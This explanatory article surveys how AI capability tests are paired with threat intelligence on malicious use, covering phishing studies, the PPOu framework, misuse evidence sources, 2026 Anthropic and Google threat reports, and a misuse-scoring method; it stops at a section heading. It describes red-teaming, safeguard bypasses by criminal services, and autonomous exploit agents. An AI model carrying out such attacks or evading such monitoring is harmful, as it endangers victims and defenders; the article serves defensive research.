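# Combining AI capability evaluations with threat intelligence on malicious use

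## What capability tests and threat intelligence each show, and why they are paired

Combining capability evaluations with threat intelligence is a way to judge how much artificial intelligence adds to the danger from criminals, terrorists and hostile states. A capability evaluation is a controlled test of what an AI system can do. Threat intelligence is evidence that analysts collect and interpret to learn who malicious actors are, what they want, how they operate and what they achieve. Researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes run most of the tests. The intelligence comes mainly from security firms, state agencies, journalists and the teams at AI companies that look for abuse of their products. Most published work on pairing the two dates from 2023 or later and is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

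### Basic terms

The least expensive capability evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers may also run a model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where attacks do no damage, or compare the work of volunteers who have the model with that of people who don't. The meaning of a result depends on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* distinguishes tests of whether a model can demonstrate a capability, tests of how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models under equal conditions. A chatbot that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, so its refusal is evidence only about its safeguards.

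*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between knowing that a model can supply a piece of information and knowing that the information helps a malicious actor. Dangerous-capability evaluations try to answer the second question, which is harder. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames that question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish.

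A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or plans malicious activity. Threat actors range from lone fraudsters to state intelligence services, and they differ in skill, money and purpose. Tradecraft means an actor's habitual methods, which security analysts divide into tactics, techniques and procedures. Getting into a company's network is a tactic, deceptive email is a technique for doing so, and one gang's habit of sending false invoices to accounts departments is a procedure. MITRE ATT&CK, or the "MITRE framework" for short, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that defenders have seen in real cyberattacks. MITRE's *Get Started* page describes tactics as the "why" of an action and techniques as the "how".

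Most attacks pass through several stages, from choosing a target to achieving the aim. This sequence is called the attack chain. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was an early attempt to consider where generative AI might help different types of attacker at different phases of a cyberattack.

A threat model sets out which actor could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Analysts use it to find bottlenecks, which are the stages costly or difficult enough to hold attackers back, because help from AI matters most there. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. If a search engine explains something just as well as a chatbot, the chatbot provides no uplift. Analysts also compare the risk with AI to baseline risk, which is the estimated risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.

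### The example of phishing

In a phishing message, the attacker poses as a bank, a colleague or a delivery firm to trick the reader into handing over money or a password. Several studies have shown that language models can write effective phishing emails. This does not mean that criminals use the models for this, or that more people lose money.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, checked crime figures to see whether reported attacks jumped after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center found no notable increase in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a programme that gave away internet domain names. The numbers then stayed roughly level into 2024. The supply of free domain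 names therefore seems to have affected the figures more than ChatGPT did, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing phishing emails was probably never the bottleneck.

Cormac Herley proposed in 2012 that scammers make their messages easy to see through on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply and the scammers waste no time on anyone else. If Herley is right, a test that rewards polished, convincing emails measures the wrong skill for that kind of fraud.

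None of this means the model is safe. People who report phishing emails seldom know who or what wrote them, so complaint totals could stay the same even if AI replaced human authors entirely. Attackers may also be slow to adopt AI, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. AI companies can monitor their own services, but they see much less of what people do with models that anyone can download and run privately. And attackers may use AI at another stage of an attack. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* mentions Russian actors who reportedly use AI to read through compromised inboxes and prepare more convincing lures. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and the claim is second-hand, but a test of email writing alone would not have covered that use.

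### Studying the actors along with the model

An early UK government assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, rated it "highly likely" that criminals would adopt generative AI, and almost certain that the technology would keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), a briefing paper published on 30 July 2024 by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, investigated adoption rather than largely assuming it. It drew on government practitioners and published literature to examine malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues thought earlier studies had concentrated on changes in the technology. They also considered how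 ready malicious actors were to adopt it, the common barriers to using it, and the wider conditions in which these actors work.

The argument is that an evaluation should cover what the model can do and also actors' preferences, their readiness to adopt technology and the dynamics within their groups. Any of these three facts about actors can keep them from using a model's capabilities. An actor with a method that works has little reason to change it. One who wants to change may lack the skill, or may not trust a service that records what users type. An individual can try a chatbot immediately, but an organisation may first have to persuade its leaders and retrain its members.

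Janjeva and colleagues also tried to anticipate what they call inflection points, at which generative AI could significantly increase the risk to society. A technical breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new application might bring one about. In malicious code, one such point would be a system that produces sophisticated malware on its own. A capability test can show that such a system exists, but judging whether any group is ready to use it requires threat intelligence.

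A later commentary from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, took up the CETaS argument around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. It calls for "intelligence-led assessments of malicious actors' tradecraft and operations" to complement capability tests. To show how lopsided current practice is, it gives the shares of evaluations that deal with model capability (85.6%), human interaction (5.3%) and systemic impact (9.1%).

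Those figures date from October 2023, and CREST has swapped the last two. A Google DeepMind post, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), gave 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) did the underlying count in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and sorted them by how much context each considered. At the capability layer, testers examine the system and its components in isolation. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system, which can include how difficult it is to use for malicious ends. The systemic layer concerns effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Weidinger and colleagues called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient".

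The percentages support CREST's case less strongly than they appear to. They cover every kind of social and ethical harm, and malicious use is only one of six categories; 83 of the evaluations concerned stereotyping, toxicity and similar harms. A study in which ordinary people chat with a bot counts as human interaction, even though it involves no threat actors. The figures show that tests with any context were rare in 2023, but they don't directly measure how often anyone had combined tests with threat intelligence.

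Two follow-ups narrow the gap somewhat. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 15 December 2023 and covered more than 200 evaluations. It found that they still concentrated on the model in isolation, and it listed malicious use among the thinly covered areas. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 evaluations that involved people. Most had participants read a model's output or hold an open-ended conversation with it. Few looked at a model helping someone with a task, such as planning a cyberattack, and few chose participants to represent a particular population. The newer studies tended to compare the model with a human or with existing technology, which is the comparison needed to measure uplift.

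### Benchmark success and real-world risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco Systems, explain the objection to capability tests by comparing them with a conventional engineering risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. A benchmark developer who picks a capability to test has identified a hazard, and the score provides part of the frequency estimate because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. The rest of the frequency estimate and the consequences are still missing, but they complain that many papers present completed tasks as direct evidence of risk.

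They would estimate frequency by asking what might lead an attacker to adopt the tool: whether it cuts the cost of an existing operation, reaches many more victims at once, needs little expertise, and gets past defences at least as well as the old method. To estimate the consequences, they consider who is likely to adopt it, whether AI makes possible an attack that nobody could mount before, and whether it enables attacks by people who previously could not have attacked at all. AI-written phishing meets the adoption criteria well, so the flat crime figures are awkward for their scheme. They suggest that the saving may be too small compared with the other costs of a phishing operation, or that researchers have been testing the wrong task.

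Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried the scheme on a common, undramatic kind of misuse: an attacker asking a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 questions based on techniques in the MITRE framework and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, repeating the run five times. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the questions. Claude answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although the scores alone might well alarm a reader. Their reason was that this kind of help speeds up known techniques without greatly reducing costs, multiplying the number of victims or enabling a complete novice to carry out an attack.

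The rating is a qualitative judgement, and the intelligence behind it was largely AI developers' own reports that such use occurs. The test was small, its automatic marking could miss valid answers, and it did not cover gaining initial access or moving between machines inside a network. Much stronger models have since replaced all three that were tested. Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed developments that would raise their estimate, including far higher accuracy in a freely downloadable model without safety training, and cheap automation of the laborious work that follows a break-in. They also wanted evaluators to report costs, which bear on an attacker's decision in a way that accuracy scores cannot. They cite a 2024 analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could complete.

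Lukošiūtė and Swanda base part of their case on the history of adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a neural network misread them. A paper first posted in 2013 drew attention to the technique and has been cited more than 18,000 times, and later researchers showed how it might fool a self-driving car. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals had used it to do harm, and people who want to defeat a camera tend to wear a mask instead.

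They raise a counterargument themselves, which is that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. They concede that their own list of factors must be incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to study. The counterargument seems strongest for attacks that have never happened, because there are no incidents to count and a capability test may be the most direct evidence available.

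### The PPOu framework

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) combines tests and field evidence to assess how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Goldstein worked at CSET and Sastry at OpenAI.

| Stage | Question | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X be used to do Y at all? | Adversarial testing by people or by other AI models |
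| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Benchmarks; laboratory, survey and field experiments; comparison with attackers' other options |
| Observed use | Do actors use X to do Y in practice? | Monitoring by AI providers; open-source investigation and journalism; incident databases |

Someone first has to choose Y, the misuse to examine, a step Goldstein and Sastry call stage 0. People could misuse a general-purpose system in an almost endless number of ways. Researchers can narrow the list by asking specialists, studying how earlier technologies were abused or building threat models, but they won't test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

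At the plausibility stage a single success is enough, and even a success at something close to Y may count. Most of the testing is done by red-teamers, who act as adversaries and try to make the system do what its owner did not intend. They can start before release. Negative results are less conclusive, because a better prompt, an extra tool or another attempt may bring out an ability that the testers missed, and no one can say how much trying is enough. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, in which testers treat the misuse as plausible if a model falls just short and further training could plausibly close the gap. They also worry about the testers' incentives, since employees may feel pressure to play down risks in a product their company wants to ship, and outside testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Even a clear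 success doesn't show whether X would help an attacker who has other means.

At the performance stage, researchers measure quality, reliability, cost, ease of use and improvement over existing methods. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment by Kreps and Kriner, who sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written by either people or a language model. The legislators' offices replied to the machine-written letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that a campaign to fake public opinion could get legislators' attention. Goldstein and Sastry's cautionary case is an exercise from June 2023, in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise included no comparison with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that did measure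 uplift had less clear results.

Performance tests also have to use stand-ins for the attackers, because it would be unethical to give a new model to the Internet Research Agency, a Russia-backed propaganda organisation, to study how the agency would use it. So even a careful experiment can't establish which actors will try to misuse a model, or how well they will do against defences that the laboratory may not have reproduced.

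Researchers use threat intelligence at the observed-use stage to learn what form misuse takes, who is behind it and how often it happens. The findings can contradict the original threat model. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to escape detection. For generative AI, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed about 200 incidents of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024 to classify the tactics involved.

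Such collections hold only what someone noticed and reported. If the hidden cases differ systematically from the visible ones, the collection is biased, and more data of the same sort may not correct it. Today's incidents are also a poor guide to the next model, which may help attackers in new ways. To look ahead, Goldstein and Sastry turn to forecasting, including expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining numerical estimates from specialists. One form is the Delphi study, in which specialists revise their estimates after considering one another's reasons. Goldstein and Sastry have modest expectations of forecasting. By 2023, actual results on a mathematics benchmark were well ahead of expert forecasts, and in a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, the forecasts in most of the papers were right less than half the time.

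In practice the stages overlap. Performance experiments are slow and may run alongside investigations of real misuse, and an unexpected incident can prompt red-teamers to test something they had never considered. The framework deals mainly with people using AI, and much less with AI agents that act on their own. It also covers only the likelihood of harm. CSET's short summary leaves severity to other research, so an assessor would also need something like Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions about consequences. Goldstein and Sastry also don't offer a formula for weighing a high test score against a lack of recorded incidents. Later researchers have worked on parts of that problem. A Google DeepMind framework selects tests by following real attack chains, and quantitative models express the risk in numbers.

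## Collecting evidence on how malicious actors use AI

The observed-use stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework depends on records of how attackers have used AI. Most come from four kinds of source: AI companies' records of how customers use their models, forensic investigations of break-ins, criminal forums and markets, and hacking tools that anyone can download. The Substack essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares such sources by how much they reveal, who controls them and whether they will last.

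| Source | What an analyst can see | What usually stays hidden | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage records | The attacker's requests and the model's answers | Use of other companies' models or privately run ones; often the outcome | The AI company |
| Forensic work after an incident | What the attacker did on the victim's systems | Whether AI took part, and how | The victim and any firm it hires |
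| Criminal forums and markets | Goods, prices and opinions | Skilled groups; links to particular attacks | Anyone who can get in |
| Public offensive tools | How a tool works and how well it performs | Better private tools; who is using the public ones | Anyone |

### AI companies' usage records

People usually reach a commercial model over the internet, through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can log the requests and answers. An investigator with access to these logs can follow an attacker's project across sessions. No other source gives such direct evidence of how attackers use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used its records to classify the techniques of 832 banned accounts and to uncover a state-backed espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025.

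The logs contain much less information about results. An attacker may ask for malicious code and never run it, or run it and fail. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), describes propagandists who used AI to produce articles and other material that GTIG had not found in circulation.

Investigators can also misidentify an attacker from logs. An API key is a password that identifies a paying customer, so anyone who uses a stolen key appears in the logs as its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

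The public learns of a case from an AI company only if the attacker chose that company's model, the company's monitoring caught the activity and the company decided to publish it. Published cases therefore likely under-represent careful attackers and incidents that would embarrass the company.

### Forensic work after an incident

After a break-in, investigators examine system logs and any malicious software left behind. They can often work out what the attacker did, but it is much harder to tell whether AI helped. Sometimes the software contains evidence of AI use. For example, PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security firm ESET first identified, sent requests to Google's Gemini model while it ran. Actions too fast for a human can also suggest that the attacker used AI.

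Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' own servers. *How Durable* mentions two examples. Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Check Point Research watched the infrastructure behind the VoidLink malware and reconstructed how its developer used AI to build it.

Without such access, investigators have to infer how attackers used AI from the traces it leaves. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, although it did not think the model was Gemini. The code had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote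 the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code. GTIG also based its conclusion on the flaw being in the program's logic, because the strongest language models are good at spotting such mistakes.

*How Durable* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, and many incidents aren't investigated thoroughly enough to show whether AI was involved. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) adds that defenders responding to an intrusion rarely need to know whether AI wrote the code, because their job is to contain the attack. An incident report that doesn't mention AI is therefore weak evidence that the attacker didn't use it.

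### Criminal forums and markets

Security firms, police and academics read the forums and chat channels where criminals sell tools and exchange advice. One study covered 100 million forum posts. Dupont and colleagues collected conversations from January to July 2025 and found criminals debating which models to adopt and generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks. The essay *How Durable* summarises their work but treats this finding as probably out of date.

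Much of what people write on underground platforms is uninformed or advertising. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. An analyst who believed both advertisements would have recorded an independent model and a source of cheap Claude access, neither of which existed. The Paris Peace Forum repeats an industry estimate that mentions of malicious AI tools on underground platforms grew by about 200% between 2023 and 2024, but a mention may be an advertisement, a complaint or a joke.

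Prices are harder to fake, but they can have more than one explanation. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that GTIG saw marketplace prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than double in 2026. GTIG attributes this to growing demand. A shortage would also raise prices, for instance if AI companies were closing stolen accounts more quickly.

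Skilled groups rarely trade or talk on these forums, so the posts mainly show the habits of ordinary criminals. Even those posts seldom connect AI to a specific attack.

### Publicly available offensive tools

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Some AI agents that automate parts of this work are free, including PentestGPT, HexStrike-AI and PentAGI, and attackers download them too. In May, GTIG described a suspected Chinese state-linked actor using HexStrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, gives defenders guidance on this kind of intrusion. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, mentions two more cases from GTIG's November edition: an intruder in the US aerospace sector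 used a tool called CAIRN, and another actor scanned organisations in Asia with a customised version of PentAGI.

This is the easiest of the four sources to combine with a capability evaluation. A tester can take the tool that real attackers use, connect it to a current model, and measure how far it gets in a cyber range.

The result is only a minimum, because sophisticated attackers probably have better tools of their own, and the maker of HexStrike-AI held back parts of it for fear of helping attackers. Download counts don't distinguish attackers from the defenders and students who use the same code. Published tools may also become less informative as models become able to write such software themselves.

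### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report presents case studies of activity that its threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas of harm: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). The team labels the actors with codes beginning GTG, for "generative threat group". It used what it learned to strengthen Claude's safeguards and, where it considered this appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

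Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. For example, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations, but those operations were selected partly for novelty. The team found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, which it notes have strong safeguards. Attackers may also have found the other models good enough, or the team may have missed some activity.

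The team judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Investigators of a real operation see only what happened with AI, so unlike researchers running a controlled trial, they have to estimate what the same people would have done without it.

One example is GTG-20006, which Anthropic describes as a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian and European government, military and diplomatic bodies, but also makers of drones and drone parts.

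The evidence on speed concerns the group's hacking tools. In the past, a spy group had to spend time and money replacing its tools once security products could detect them. GTG-20006 had AI agents check for detection and rebuild the tools automatically, which Anthropic infers shifts the burden back to defenders. As for scale, the investigators counted more than 20 targeted organisations and saw AI extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The evidence on depth is that the group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to keeping access to compromised accounts. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work.

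The logs are strong evidence that AI did this work, but the size of the uplift is less certain. Anthropic compares the operation with how espionage groups have generally worked, rather than with this group's own output before it had Claude. If the link to Midnight Blizzard is right, the group was breaking into well-defended networks years before ChatGPT existed. The count of 20 organisations combines planning, reconnaissance and live operations, so it is not a count of successful break-ins. Anthropic also adds "at least in theory" to its claim that such attackers can now outpace defenders. Microsoft's July 2026 report on one of the operation's methods provides some outside confirmation that the operation took place, but the evidence for AI's part in it comes mainly from Anthropic.

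Uplift is easier to argue for when the attackers are few or inexperienced. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations, included two undergraduates. The students were not complete beginners, since one had interned at a security company. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

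Anthropic concludes from such cases that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. This is a problem for threat intelligence because analysts have often treated skilled work as a hint that a state was involved. Anthropic also sees a greater risk in attackers working faster and against more targets along the whole attack chain than in AI developing exploits, which it thinks many commentators focus on too much. An evaluation that tested only exploit-writing would miss most of this increase in speed and scale.

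### Google's threat reports

Google runs a major AI model, Gemini, and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) can therefore combine Gemini's usage records with evidence from victims' networks and its own tracking of hacking groups. When the same attacker appears in both the usage records and the network evidence, analysts can see the attacker's requests and their consequences. GTIG's reports also cover attackers' use of other companies' models, which Gemini's logs would not show.

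Google published editions in February, May, September and November 2026, and they show how quickly attackers' use of AI agents changed. In February, GTIG saw attackers beginning to show interest in building agents. In May, it described attackers using agents against real targets, although the most common use of language models was still ordinary research and troubleshooting. CyberInsider reported that the September edition included a financially motivated actor who used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. GTIG still had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

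The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch to find the flaw that the patch fixed. The system then drafts an exploit and runs it without waiting for human approval. GTIG discovered it on a server that the operator had left exposed. A comment in the configuration was in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

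In *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Bernardone, 2026), GTIG analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls this "the first example that we identified" of an attacker automating the whole sequence from finding a flaw to gaining access. Others may have done it earlier without anyone noticing. The system ran without a human, but somebody still had to set it up and supply the keys for the AI models. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it contained other attack scripts too, so the data alone don't prove what exploit_agent achieved.

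The same edition describes a case where test and field evidence support each other unusually well. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in print-management servers made by PaperCut, an Australian company. Once the flaws were public, security researchers and the firm Huntress used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, another security firm, tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably relied on language models to build its exploits. The researchers showed that models could build such exploits, and the campaign suggests that criminals were using that ability within days.

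Google also sells protection against the threats it reports. It published the November findings on the same day as *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its Gemini-based defence product alongside news of the autonomous attacks. The findings may be accurate, but Google has a commercial reason to emphasise dramatic cases, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying logs.

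The headline of ITPro's September article, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, comes from John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst. If he is right, finding AI in one more incident adds little information. The Paris Peace Forum similarly argues that policymakers most need to know how much capability AI adds and what effects it has.

### Whether the evidence will last

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that the most advanced attacks will become harder to observe, even as analysts collect more data overall. Its main reason is the spread of open-weight models, which attackers can download and run privately, so the developer has no usage records to search. Attackers have a reason to switch if open-weight models are about as cost-effective as hosted ones, if the safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the strongest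 models. AI companies therefore face a trade-off, because a safeguard that drives an attacker away also stops the company from observing that attacker.

Attackers who keep using hosted models can split a task across several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of it. Forensic work may not reveal the rest, because attackers can fake the behaviour that investigators associate with AI, and models may get better at leaving few traces. Criminals may also move their conversations to private channels.

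The 2026 reports give this argument mixed support. Many attackers still want hosted models. A suspected Russian state operation used Claude throughout its work, and ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from their victims and used them for further attacks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. These efforts suggest that open-weight models don't serve attackers equally well, although stolen keys are also attractive because someone else pays the bill. Attacks run on stolen keys still leave records with the AI company, so investigators have evidence of what the attacker did even when they can't identify the attacker.

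Two other findings support the prediction, because Google could not have made either from Gemini's records alone. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several hosted models and others running locally, so no single company's logs could have covered the whole operation. GTIG learned of the operation from an exposed server. In the zero-day case from May, the criminals apparently did not use Gemini, and GTIG had to infer AI involvement from the code.

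Riley reports that autonomous agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect. This advantage for defenders may not last, because attackers have good reason to make their agents quieter. Proving which model took part in an intrusion is also still harder than detecting the intrusion.

The reports can't show how much malicious use analysts can no longer see, because they include only what analysts detected. If many skilled groups had moved to private models in 2025, the 2026 reports might look much the same as if they hadn't. *How Durable* recommends developing sources that don't depend on AI companies, such as honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers' agents and record what they do. It also calls for evaluations of how well models can conceal their activity during an attack, which could give some warning of when forensic evidence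 is likely to become unreliable.

### Proposals for sharing evidence

The Paris Peace Forum's white paper, published in July 2026, explains why the existing records are hard to combine. AI developers see what attackers ask of a model but rarely see what happens next. Network security firms see suspicious traffic, and firms that protect individual devices see malicious files and processes, but neither can see requests to the model. The three groups keep their records in different formats and under different legal rules.

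There is also no agreed standard for deciding whether an incident is AI-related. The white paper cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers' AI-enabled operations rose by about 89% in 2025. Without a common definition, it is difficult to know how much of such a rise comes from changes in attackers' behaviour and how much from analysts looking harder for AI.

Public incident databases depend heavily on news coverage. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives an AI-generated summary of what Google's GTIG reported in September. The entry makes the case easier to find but adds no new observation, so counting it separately from Google's report would count the same evidence twice.

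RAND, an American research organisation, ran a trial of how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial and proposes that threat intelligence teams and AI companies build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Such correlations would not prove that AI increased the activity, since the attackers who adopt AI may already be the more active ones.

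*How Durable* proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. AI companies, cloud platforms and other businesses that run the infrastructure for AI agents would report signs of suspicious activity to the exchange, which would look for connections between the reports. This would address attackers' splitting of their work between companies. The proposal is modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, which already deals with online scams.

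The Paris Peace Forum has gone further and launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) for AI companies, security firms, researchers, civil society groups and public agencies. The white paper promised an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition planned for November 2026. Members keep control of their own records, and the network periodically combines what they have published or choose to contribute rather than exchanging threat data live. Companies with secrets to protect may find that easier to accept, but the index would depend on which cases they choose to disclose. The Forum concedes that combined records may not show whether AI materially improved a particular phishing campaign or piece of malware, but expects them to be more useful for tracking changes across many attacks.

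## Scoring observed misuse in 832 banned accounts

A single case shows what AI did for one attacker, but an assessor also needs to know what attackers usually ask for and which attackers deserve the most attention. To find out, Anthropic examined the records of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity by the MITRE framework and gives each account a risk score that combines evidence about the attacker with a judgement about the model.

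### From banned account to MITRE technique

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It banned other accounts for cyber misuse during the year, but Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. They summarized the activity in each account, identified the tactics, techniques and procedures in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of the MITRE framework. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques, including narrower variants that MITRE calls sub-techniques.

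An observation appears to mean that a technique turned up at least once in an account's summary, since the average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques. If so, the data show the range of help an attacker wanted but not the amount. Someone who asked once for help disguising a file would count the same as someone whose AI agent disguised a thousand files.

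Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one person can open several accounts and several people can share one. A group that split its work across five accounts could look like five attackers, each with narrow interests.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes an analysis of the first 11 months of data. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, which suggests that attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster or on a larger scale. The method may exaggerate this somewhat, because it sorts activity into a catalogue of known techniques, which has no category for new ones.

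### The AI Risk Enablement Score

Anthropic calls its measure the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is; technical sophistication; threat intelligence about the actor; efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm; the risk of the interface used |
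| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation |

Vulnerability here refers to the model, not to a weakness in the victim's defences as it does in ordinary risk analysis. An actor gets more points for using Claude Code or the API than for using the chat page, because they make attacks easier to automate. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which automatically look for harmful use, score impact, and investigators add their own assessment. Claude grades technical sophistication from the actor's prompts and use of tools.

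The threat part therefore comes from evidence about the actor, the vulnerability part is a judgement about the model, and the impact part depends on both. Guru and colleagues list safety classifiers and threat intelligence as inputs, but not benchmarks or cyber-range tests, so the judgement about the model seems to come from observed misuse rather than from a capability evaluation in the strict sense.

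Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. This is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues add the scores instead because they want to know which cases defenders should look at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an actor with obvious criminal intent scores 28 for threat and 30 for vulnerability after getting working malware from the model, but has no known victim and scores 0 for impact. Multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 58, so adding keeps the case visible before anyone is hurt. Adding the scores also flags an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous tool while experimenting, without malicious intent.

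However, very different cases can have the same total score. A skilled spy who got little help from the model and a beginner who got a great deal might both score 50. Investigators would want to watch the spy, while the beginner's case is more of a reason to change the model's safeguards. Anyone using the score for either purpose needs to see its three parts separately. Guru and colleagues also caution that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

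### What attackers asked for and who scored highest

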